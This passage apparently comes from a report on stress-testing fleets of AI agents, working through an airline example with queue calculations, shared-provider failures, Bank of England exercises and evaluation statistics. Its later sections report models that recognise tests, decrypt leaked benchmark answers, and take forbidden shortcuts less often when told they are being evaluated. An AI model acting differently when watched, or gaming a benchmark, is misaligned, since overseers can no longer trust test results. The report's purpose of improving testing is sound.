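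Limited exposure protects passengers, but it also prevents overload. At 1,000 contacts an hour, 2% is 20 contacts. Even if the agents escalated all of them, the staff would have about 40 cases an hour, well below the 120 they could handle. To test the queue, the airline would have to shrink capacity in proportion to traffic, say by giving a tenth of the traffic a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the rate limit. This is an imperfect copy, because a difficult case stops the whole queue when there is only one reviewer, while in a team of ten the others can keep working.

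Live experiments are best for questions about the real equipment, such as whether the login for the backup provider still works. That can't be tested in a simulation, because the tester will have given it a working login. Any harm from a live experiment must be small and reversible. Simulation with real agents is better for testing overload, rare combinations of disruptions, and anything that could cancel a real ticket.

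A tabletop exercise suits decisions that people make. It can test whether staff know who may suspend the agents at 7 PM on a Sunday, and whether that person knows how. AWS had no established procedure for the overload that prolonged its 2025 outage, and talking through the recovery beforehand might have revealed the gap with little effort. But participants are poor at estimating queues. They may agree that the staff would be "very busy" without calculating that the backlog would reach 480.

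### When the simulator is wrong

Agyemang and colleagues unintentionally showed how far a simulator can be from reality. When they started 11 real agents at once, 27% failed. In their simulator's 11-agent scenario, apparently modelled on that day, 73% failed. The simulated agents failed at the first error they couldn't recover from, and the researchers had set the error rates by hand. A simulator this harsh is risky too, because it could lead an operator to spend money on a bottleneck that hardly matters.

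Errors in the other direction are easier to make. Simulated passengers may be more patient and write more clearly than people stranded at an airport. A simulated tool may return a clear error message where the real one would return yesterday's seat availability. To save money, a tester may also replace most of the agents with recordings of their past responses, but recordings made on a normal day can't react to a delay.

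The best check is to replay a real disruption and compare the simulated backlog with the actual one hour by hour. Matching only the final total isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. If the airline has never had such a disruption, it can at least replay its busiest day.

Accuracy matters more here than in most simulations because the search picks scenarios on the edge of failure. On the airline's most plausible failing day, before any staff shortage, the backlog reaches exactly 360 and the airline fails if staff clear 120 cases an hour. If they can clear 130, the backlog peaks at 330 and the airline passes. The tester should vary each assumption within a realistic range and see which ones change the verdict. The airline should measure how fast its staff clear cases on a busy evening before it spends anything on a more realistic simulated passenger.

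## Adding the reactions of other agents and firms

The simulated storm includes only one airline. In a real storm, other airlines cancel flights too, and their agents look for the same empty seats, hotel rooms and spare capacity at the same backup model provider. Every airline could pass its own test by assuming these will be available, and they could all still fail in a real storm.

The ECB noticed this problem in 2026, when many banks planned to sell loans in the same crisis, but its exercise had no step to work out the effects of those sales. The Bank of England has run an exercise that includes this step, and operators can adapt it to agents.

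### Three causes of joint failure

Separate fleets can fail together because they depend on the same provider, because their models make the same mistakes, or because they all try to use the same remedy. Switching to a different model helps with some of these much more than others:

| Cause | Example | Would a different model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared provider | A cloud region fails and stops several companies' agents | Yes, if it runs somewhere else |
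| Shared errors | Two models misread a fare rule in the same way | Only if it makes different mistakes |
| Shared remedy | Five airlines' agents try to book the last 200 hotel rooms | No |

The shared provider may supply the model companies themselves. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by a Microsoft outage in November, along with schools and police departments. An operator that uses one of these companies as a backup for the other should find out which of their services had trouble that day. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, shares this concern and includes AI providers, cloud providers, and widely used software and open-source components among the dependencies that affect resilience.

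Similar reactions can do harm even when no resource runs short. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, gives an example in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. AI tools are finding so many software flaws that companies may have to install fixes much faster and more often. Each company is right to do so, but many hurried changes to connected systems could cause outages even without a cyberattack.

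### Different models, same mistakes

A second model is a better safeguard if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
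|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher if one company had developed both models, and 8 points higher if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others reached a similar conclusion with a different measure.

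The researchers also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Still, a customer with an unusual request could similarly get a wrong answer from one company's agent and then from its competitors' agents too.

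These results come from older models answering short questions, and agents have more chances to notice and correct a mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so models agree more often than they would by random guessing. The agreement rate covers only cases where both models are wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. This limits its use to an operator, because a passenger who needs a working backup is no better off if the second model makes a different mistake.

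### Acting alike without copying

Investors "herd" when they copy one another instead of relying on their own information. Early experiments with language models are fairly reassuring about this. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found that the models made more rational decisions than people had. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a trading game that reliably produces price bubbles among humans. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, and any bubbles were small.

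But the models' trading strategies varied less than people's. Agents that receive the same news and reason about it in the same way can all sell at once without watching one another. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned about this in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Finding little copying in an experiment doesn't rule out this risk. Airline agents can likewise all turn to the same hotel after the same storm warning, without copying each other.

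The kind of agent probably matters too. The ECB describes a game in which AI agents play investors who decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models understood the game better but differed more in their beliefs, which made the outcome harder to predict. We therefore shouldn't assume that all language-model agents will act alike.

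In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a larger simulation, an artificial market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The BIS wants to compare these agents with traders that follow simple rules, find out what makes the agents act alike, and see whether they amplify a shock. It also plans to test ways of changing their behaviour. An agent operator could borrow the comparison with simple rules, which would show how much of a joint failure comes from the models and how much from their shared situation.

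### The Bank of England's exercise in two rounds

In 2023 the Bank of England began its first system-wide exploratory scenario, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. The exercise's final report, Bank of England (2024), describes the method in detail. The firms received a day-by-day account of a ten-day market shock in which interest rates jumped, prices fell and a hedge fund collapsed.

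In the first round, each firm described what it would do and why. Bank of England staff checked the answers, added them up and scaled the totals to cover firms that had not taken part. They also compared what firms expected from each other. In the second round, staff made the scenario worse where the firms' combined reactions would have done damage, and asked the firms to respond again.

More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise extra cash in an emergency through repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. For over a third of those managers, every bank in the exercise would have refused to lend to at least one of their funds. The comparison exposed this problem, which nobody could have found from the funds' plans alone because those plans were sensible if the banks agreed to lend.

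Firms were sometimes too pessimistic as well. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, ask for more collateral in a crisis. The typical member expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing houses projected.

The second round was most informative about sterling corporate bonds. Banks would buy about £4 billion of them from clients, with five banks accounting for 85% of that. About £3 billion of the bonds offered for sale had no buyer. Staff then lowered the price and asked again. A few more buyers appeared, but about £2 billion remained unsold. Many sellers were following plans agreed in advance and would sell at almost any price, while most potential buyers needed weeks or months to act.

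A third round at a lower price might have closed the gap. The exercise therefore shows that the market would seize up, but not how far prices would have to fall for it to work again.

The exercise's results also aged quickly, and those of a joint test of agents would go out of date even faster. The firms used their positions from October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash through repo on British government bonds than they borrowed. A year later they were large net borrowers. The Bank of England estimated that in a similar shock, a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to them could cause up to £5 billion of extra government bond sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise.

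Like the ECB's exercise, this one had no pass mark, and the Bank of England promised not to publish information about individual firms. The Bank is using the method again with 46 volunteers (*Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026) and expects to publish the final report in 2027.

### Britain's planned tests of AI and cloud failures

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee said the Bank of England and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI, and called the Bank's approach to AI "wait and see". In April Breeden rejected that description and agreed that such tests are valuable, but did not promise a separate one. Instead, the Bank would add AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests and work with other countries to simulate when trading agents herd. In October the Bank was still considering how to test AI's effect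 on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* examines a failure at a cloud provider during 2026, with findings due in summer 2027. Participation is voluntary, and companies that the Bank doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers, which could bring in the technology suppliers whose capacity other participants are counting on. An industry group simulated a similar failure in October.

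In the July letter, Bailey wrote that future tests would probably have to put more weight on disruptions that hit many firms at once or spread through shared technology suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more closely.

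The 2027 operational test will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) also describes an exercise planned for December on how authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

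These plans seem mainly about attackers who use AI. That is a reasonable priority, but a bank could do well in such a test without learning what would happen if its own agents and its competitors' agents all lost access to the same model provider. Project Logos comes closer to that question, although it covers trading rather than payments or customer service.

### A procedure for fleets of agents

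The Bank of England's method needs only small changes to work for agents:

1. The coordinator gives every company the same scenario and sets a failure threshold for the whole group, such as 5,000 customers waiting more than three hours.
2. Each company runs its own fleet through the scenario and reports which remedies it would use, how much of each, and when.
3. The coordinator adds up the demand for each remedy and asks the supplier how much it could really provide.
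4. The shortfall becomes a new condition. If a backup can accept only 60% of requests, each company repeats the run from the beginning with 40% of its requests rejected.
5. The companies report again. The rounds continue until the totals change by less than, say, 2%, the group crosses its failure threshold, or it becomes clear that the totals will never settle.

Each round replays the same few hours, so five rounds don't represent an outage five times as long. Companies could skip the rounds by putting their agents into one shared simulator, where the agents would compete for the backup directly. Few competitors are likely to agree to that, because it would reveal much more about how their agents work than reporting totals does.

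In step 2, companies should report what their agents did as well as what managers planned. The airline's managers may have planned for agents to switch to the backup once, while the logs may show that the agents switched back and forth.

### Five companies with one backup

The airline and four other companies each handle 1,000 conversations an hour. All five use the same model provider and have chosen the same backup, which has room for 3,000 more conversations an hour (all numbers are invented). When the airline tests the switch with no other company switching, the backup has three times the room the airline needs.

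If the main provider fails, 5,000 conversations an hour go to the backup, which accepts 60% of them. That includes 600 of the airline's 1,000 conversations an hour. The other 400 go to the airline's staff, along with the usual 2% of the 600 that the backup accepts. The staff therefore receive 412 cases an hour but can clear only 120. After about 74 minutes, 360 passengers are waiting and the airline has failed.

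The coordinator now tells all five companies about the 60%. Each company can either cut back to its 550 urgent conversations an hour and send each request once, or keep sending all 1,000 and resend each rejected request until the backup accepts it. The second option takes an average of 1 ÷ (share accepted) attempts per conversation, so a lower acceptance rate produces more traffic.

If all five cut back, they send 2,750 requests an hour and the backup accepts every one. If one company keeps resending, the share accepted rises from 60% to 78%, 86%, 89% and 90% in successive rounds, and settles at 91%. The outcome gets much worse as more companies do the same:

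| Companies that keep resending | Requests per hour once settled | Urgent conversations lost at the other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,750 | None |
| 1 | 3,300 | 9% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 39% |
| 3 or 4 | Never settles | Rises toward 100% |

With three companies, the totals no longer settle because the companies together need 3,000 conversations an hour, which is the backup's full capacity. Retries inside one fleet can cause a similar overload, but here each company's software may be working as its engineers intended.

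A company that resends while the others cut back gets all 1,000 of its conversations through, which leaves less capacity for its competitors' customers. Companies are therefore unlikely to keep an informal promise to cut back throughout a real outage. If the backup provider enforced a limit of 600 conversations an hour for each company, resending would no longer give an advantage, and all five companies could serve their urgent customers.

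The backup can also be overloaded in every other round. Suppose all five companies cut back in the second round, see that the backup rejected nothing, and return to full traffic in the third. The backup is overloaded again, so they cut back in the fourth, and the cycle repeats. The same could happen in a real outage, so the coordinator should report it as a finding and then ask the companies to return gradually, for example by restoring a tenth of their normal traffic every 15 minutes as long as the backup rejects nothing.

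### What one operator can do alone

The airline doesn't know who else has chosen its backup, but it can work out how much of the backup it needs. If the backup accepts a share *a* of its conversations, then:

cases for staff per hour = 1,000 × (1 − a) + 20 × a

In a three-hour outage, the airline fails when this reaches 240, which happens when *a* falls to about 78%. This small reverse stress test needs no data from anyone else. The airline can also use the result in negotiations, by asking the provider to reserve capacity for 780 conversations an hour in the contract.

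The airline can also imitate the other companies by running five copies of its own fleet against one simulated backup. Real companies' reactions will vary more, so the test may exaggerate how closely their actions coincide, but it would reveal the danger of resending.

To check for shared errors, the airline can give the same 2,000 past cases to its main model and its backup. If each mishandles 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will mishandle about five of the same cases. If the overlap is 40, the backup is a poor check on the main model, whether because those cases are hard or because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The airline should send cases like those 40 to its staff.

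For the worst outages, the airline could keep a minimal service that doesn't depend on either provider, such as a small model on its own servers that handles only the simplest rebookings. Bailey suggests a "stand-in facility" of this sort for critical financial services.

No single operator can find out the total demand for a shared remedy. A coordinator has to hear from both the companies that plan to use it and the supplier that would provide it. Voluntary participation may be enough to discover a problem, as it was in the Bank of England's exercise. But rationing capacity requires someone with authority over the supplier or its customers, because each company does better by ignoring a voluntary limit.

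Financial firms have regulators who could act as coordinators. An airline, a retailer and a delivery company have no regulator in common, so the backup provider may be the most practical coordinator. It can already see all of its customers' traffic and enforce limits on it. But it earns money by selling the same spare capacity to several customers, so they would have good reason to want an outside auditor to check its figures.

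## Scoring the runs and deciding what they support

The airline's tester now has logs from several hundred simulated storms, outages and login failures. Managers want to know whether the fleet of agents is safe to run and what to change. A run that shows no problems is harder to interpret than one that leaves 480 passengers waiting, because the tester may have measured the wrong thing, run too few scenarios, or tested agents that recognized the test.

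### What to measure in a stressed run

Take the storm with the staff shortage. For three hours, from 0:30 to 3:30, 240 escalations arrive each hour and the remaining staff clear 80. The tester could record the following (the last two results are invented):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of failure | The wait for a person passes three hours at 2:00 |
| Warning time | The wait passes one hour at 1:00, an hour before the failure |
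| Worst point | 480 cases and a six-hour wait at 3:30 |
| Total waiting | 2,640 passenger-hours |
| Time to recover | Eight hours after the storm ends |
| Irreversible actions | 15 passengers lose seats that day, against a limit of ten |
| Quality of escalations | A quarter of the cases did not need a person |

With fewer staff, the wait reaches three hours when only 240 cases are waiting, well below the airline's threshold of 360. A tester who tracked the number of cases would record the failure 45 minutes late, so it is better to measure the wait itself.

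Total waiting is the sum of every passenger's time in the queue. About 73% of it occurs after the storm ends. Pan and colleagues recommend also measuring how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions the controls stop before those actions have any outside effect.

The tester should also find out how service declines before it fails. With a full team and a 6.9% escalation rate, there is no queue until contacts reach about 1.7 times their normal level. After three hours, the wait is about half an hour at twice the normal level, just over two hours at three times, and three hours at 3.5 times. Staff have time to react to a gradual decline like this. If the fleet instead went from no queue to a permanent one between 2 and 2.1 times the normal level, the tester should suspect that retries are keeping it overloaded.

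An agent may escalate a case it could have handled, or keep one that needed a person. To estimate how often each happens, the tester can have experienced staff review samples of both the escalated cases and the rest. In this storm, removing the unnecessary quarter of escalations would leave 180 cases an hour and lower the peak backlog from 480 to 300. *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes an agent's performance from the reliability of the deployed system, which also depends on whether the right cases reach a person, how much that person helps, and what the help costs.

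### How average task success hides a failed run

The agent could still get an excellent score for task success in the storm scenario. A grader that checks only each passenger's final booking gives the agent full marks even if the passenger waited six hours for it.

Irreversible mistakes barely affect the average either. If agents lose a passenger's seat in 1 of every 5,000 conversations normally and 1 of every 1,000 during the storm, the day's total rises from about 5 to about 15. That exceeds the airline's limit, but the extra mistakes lower task success during the storm by only 0.08 percentage points.

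Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately from frequency, weighting each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to how serious it is. This is more informative than a success rate, but four minor violations still count as much as a severe one. The airline should report its lost seats as a plain count.

Averages across runs can mislead too. Suppose two versions of the agents each go through the storm 20 times, and both have an average peak wait of two hours. The first version's peak wait is close to two hours every time. The second's is half an hour in ten runs and three and a half hours in the other ten, so it fails half the time. Variation like this is likely. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often didn't do so consistently, even with the setting for random word choice at zero where the model allowed it.

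### How often the fleet will fail

Managers usually want to know how often the fleet will fail in service. If the scenarios do not overlap, the answer is:

chance of failure = sum over scenarios of (chance of the scenario × chance of failure within it)

With invented numbers, and frequencies per year, this might give:

| Scenario | Times a year | Runs that failed | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
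| Storm with stale seat data | 0.5 | 12 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Model provider outage | 2 | 6 of 60 | 0.20 |
| Login service failure | 0.2 | 18 of 20 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 0.68 |

The airline should therefore expect a failure about every 18 months, plus any from scenarios missing from the list. A stress test provides only the third column. The tester could run the storm 10,000 times without learning how often such storms happen. That frequency has to come from weather and incident records. If such storms happen twice as often as the airline thinks, the total rises to 0.98.

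The table also helps the airline decide what to fix. A login failure is the most dangerous scenario once it happens, but the storm causes more failures over a year.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose engineers improve the switch to the backup provider, and the agents then get through 60 new simulated outages without a failure. The true chance of failure could still be above zero. If it is p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p:

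95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 60 runs, the bound is 5%. With two outages a year, the airline can say with 95% confidence that they will cause a failure no more than once in ten years on average, provided it has their frequency right and the simulated outages resemble real ones. Showing the same thing by watching ordinary operation would take about 11,000 days, or 30 years, without a failure. The stress test is much quicker because it skips the days without an outage.

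Ruling out a failure that happens on 1 day in 4,500, the lower estimate for the airline's queue, would take about 13,500 clean days, or 37 years. Carmakers have the same difficulty. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no more than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The same formula gives this figure, since 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

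The formula is only as reliable as the count of failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the airline's simulator doesn't record lost seats, every run will appear to have none.

The tester should also set the number of runs in advance. If a failure appears in run 40 and engineers repair it, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

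### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 95

A three-hour storm involves about 10,500 conversations but is only one trial of whether the queue fails. Kaur (2026) gives a similar warning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about tests in which an expert attacks a model with a hundred prompts, each based on the last response. Such a test is also one trial, and counting it as a hundred makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

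Repeated runs of one scenario also overlap in what they reveal. If the agents cope with a particular storm once, they will probably cope with it again. The usual correction is:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, one run's result does not help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way.

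Suppose the tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. The 1,000 runs then give as much information as about 95 independent runs (1,000 ÷ 10.5). If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs.

Kaur points out that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent runs is only a rough approximation. A more careful method is a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own chance of failure. With these numbers it gives a bound of about 1.7%, still more than five times the naive figure.

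More repeats would hardly help. With 40 runs per scenario instead of 20, the effective sample size rises only from 95 to 98, and no number of repeats can raise it above 100, because each scenario counts as at most 1 ÷ ρ independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an even lower limit when language models rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The airline's tester would do better to run 200 scenarios five times each, which gives an effective sample size of 333 from the same total of 1,000 simulations.

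Repeats are still useful for estimating how often the fleet fails in one scenario. The correction matters when the tester wants to draw conclusions about scenarios that nobody has run. The scenarios the tester did run must also be a random sample of the plausible ones, so the tester can't apply the formula to a set that a search program picked because it was harmful.

When no run fails, the tester can't calculate ρ from the failures. The similarity of peak waits within each scenario is a rough guide to ρ, and assuming a high ρ is safer than assuming zero.

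For averages such as the mean peak wait, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when results within a group are similar. Clustered standard errors can be unreliable in small tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups directly gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

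Comparing two versions of the agents takes more runs than setting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that 299 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, but detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 runs of each version. Exposing both versions to the same random events reduces the number of runs needed. More runs won't settle the comparison if one version handles storms better and the other handles login failures better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of agents would stay the same with new tasks, benchmarks or supporting software, and finds that adding tasks doesn't always make the ranking more reliable.

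### Agents tuned to known scenarios

Engineers naturally work on the scenarios the agents failed. After a few months, the agents' instructions may contain a rule for every storm in the test set and still not help them in a new one. The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models is partly about this problem.

The standard remedy is to hold some scenarios back. If the agents pass 48 of 50 known scenarios but only 31 of 50 held-out ones of similar difficulty, engineers have probably fitted the agents to the known scenarios. A difference of 48 to 44 could easily be due to chance.

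Once engineers study why the agents failed a held-out scenario, it is no longer held out, so the tester needs a steady supply of new ones. Scenarios can also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a public test of finding obscure facts on the web. The test's answers had spread through papers, blog posts and code discussions, and in some cases the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. An agent with web access could also find a stress scenario that the airline had posted online.

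Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep held-out sets and control access to them. That would help with leaks and conflicts of interest.

### Agents that recognize the test

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies did best. The researchers asked the models directly, and models may notice less when nobody asks.

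Developers report that models also notice tests without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its developer's safety report) shows that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess another model's alignment because that model mentioned being tested so often.

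It is less clear how much this changes what models do. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

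In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was right and for the worse if it was wrong.

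The other experiment, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. With an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative, used a single task and took a couple of days. The two experiments' results may still be consistent, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

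For the airline, test awareness could bias the results in either direction. An agent that suspects a test of its caution might escalate everything and overload the staff, while one that decides the passengers aren't real might sell seats it would otherwise have checked. The tester can check for this by running the same storm with no mention of a test, with a correct description of the test's purpose, and with a wrong one. If the results differ a lot, the agents' behaviour depends on what they think the test is for, and the tester should trust the results less. Even if the results don't differ, the agents may have recognized the test in every version.

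Replaying real incidents removes many of the clues. OpenAI used a similar method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It removed identifying details from real conversations in a recent deployment, then had a new model continue them. The airline could replay the conversations from its last bad storm. But the recorded passengers can't respond to anything the new agents do differently, so after the first few messages a simulated passenger has to take over. Replays are also limited to disruptions that have already happened.

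Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results together with how easily models can detect the test. The airline's tester could ask the model to tell simulated storms from real ones, then fix whatever reveals the simulation. The real examples should come from the same model or a closely related one. In the researchers' data, every model judged conversations produced by Claude to be more like real use, a difference that would distort the comparison.

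### When the simulator differs from the world

The airline can check the simulator whenever something small goes wrong. Suppose the seat data fails for 40 minutes one afternoon. The simulator predicts that agents will escalate 7% of contacts, but they actually escalate 12%. At that rate, the airline fails when contacts reach twice their normal number, rather than about 3.5 times. The tester should write down the prediction before looking at the logs, because a difference is easy to explain away afterwards.

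Incident counts should also be reported with a measure of how much work the agents did. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with disengagements, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements in California and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove so much further that its rate was 0.08 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.59 for Zoox. The airline should record contacts handled and hours of disruption along with its failures, or its agents will appear to be getting worse as the fleet grows.

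Most live incidents are mild, which limits what they can confirm about a simulator. It may correctly predict the effects of a 40-minute data failure and still miss the point at which retries make up most of the load. If its predictions match what happens in small incidents, its predictions for large ones become more believable but remain unproven.

### When results expire

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an earlier configuration may no longer be valid after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, so the operator should retest whatever the change affects. Retesting everything after every edit would be too expensive for most operators. The airline could decide in advance how much to repeat:

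| Trigger | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model or model provider | The whole fixed set and fresh held-out scenarios |
| New tool, prompt or fare rule | Scenarios that involve it, plus one full storm |
| Normal contacts up 25% since the last test | Scenarios that depend on load |
| Fewer staff, or slower handling of cases | The queue calculation, then the storm |
| A live incident that the simulator predicted badly | Everything, after correcting the simulator |
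| Three months without any other trigger | A small sample of the fixed set |

The last trigger is included because a provider may change a model without announcing it. A short daily test of the agents' behaviour could catch some of these changes sooner. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a tool for this purpose, calls test awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test. A model that recognises the daily test could show no change in it yet behave differently with passengers.

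### Pass marks and diagnosis

A pass mark is simple and hard to dispute. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from pilot to full service, with higher minimums for agents that act without human approval. They also warn that people can game such metrics or use a good score to justify launching too early.

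The evidence needed to pass should depend on the cost of being wrong. Under Kaur's rule, an operator launches only when:

chance the fleet is unsafe × cost of launching an unsafe fleet ≤ chance it is safe × cost of a needless delay

Suppose the airline's managers think the new agents are equally likely to fail in 10% of provider outages (unsafe) or 1% (acceptable). They also judge that launching an unsafe fleet would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, so they need the odds that the fleet is unsafe to fall to 1 in 100 before launching. Each clean run multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, so reaching that threshold takes 49 clean, independent runs. If the choice were between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would take 915. Managers should agree on the costs and starting odds before they see any results, since both are judgements that are easy to adjust afterwards.

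Most of the scenarios that a search finds are suited to diagnosis. They lie on the edge of failure, so learning what pushed the fleet there matters more than whether it passed. The airline could use pass marks only for irreversible actions and its fixed set of scenarios, and judge the other runs by what engineers learn from them.

### The airline's choices

On the airline's most plausible failing day, with 240 escalations an hour and all staff present, the main options compare as follows (the 4% and 9.9% are invented):

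| Option | Longest wait | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 3 hours | Passengers in the queue |
| Staff for 180 cases an hour | 1 hour | The airline, and some passengers |
| Staff for 240 cases an hour | None | The airline |
| Accept only half the contacts | None | About 5,250 callers turned away |
| Offer a simpler choice of flights, so agents escalate 4% | 30 minutes | Passengers who get a worse flight |
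| Block seat changes when data is stale and escalate them, so agents escalate 9.9% | 5 hours 40 minutes | Passengers in the queue |

Staffing for 240 cases an hour prevents a backlog, but only if the staff can work. If the storm keeps a third of them at home, capacity falls to 160 and the wait reaches an hour and a half. The extra staff should therefore be on call outside the storm area or able to work from home. Even full staffing would be too little if stale data made agents escalate 15% of contacts, which would send staff 525 cases an hour.

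Capping contacts makes the airline's results look perfect because the callers it turns away never enter the queue. Many of them may need help as urgently as those who get through, and some will call again. If the airline uses a cap, it should count unserved callers as part of the harm and turn away people flying next week before those flying tonight. A cap on the number of agents has the same effect once every agent is busy.

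Blocking seat changes protects passengers from irreversible mistakes but nearly doubles the wait if every blocked request goes to a person. The agents could instead save each request and complete it when the data is correct again. That works for someone travelling tomorrow, but a passenger whose last possible flight leaves in an hour still needs a person.

Giving the agents fewer flights to choose from looks like the best place to start, because it costs little and cuts the wait to half an hour. The airline has to test this first, since the agents may then put families on separate flights or book connections that passengers can't make.

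Whether to pay for standby staff as well depends on how often such days happen. Suppose the staff would cost $200,000 a year and each failure costs the airline $500,000 in hotels and compensation. At 1 failing day in 230, failures cost about $790,000 a year, so the staff are well worth paying for. At 1 in 4,500, failures cost only about $41,000 a year, far less than the staff would, so hiring them isn't justified on this measure. The break-even point is one failure every two and a half years. More runs of the storm can't settle how often such days happen, but better records of how contacts and escalations rise together might.

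If managers accept the risk, they should do so in writing. The document should name the person responsible and state the range of likely frequencies, the expected harm to passengers and the fixes the airline rejected. It should expire on a set date, or earlier if a retest trigger occurs. A manager who has to sign a statement that 360 passengers may face a three-hour wait about every eight months, or perhaps only once in 12 years, will probably ask what the simpler choice of flights would cost.
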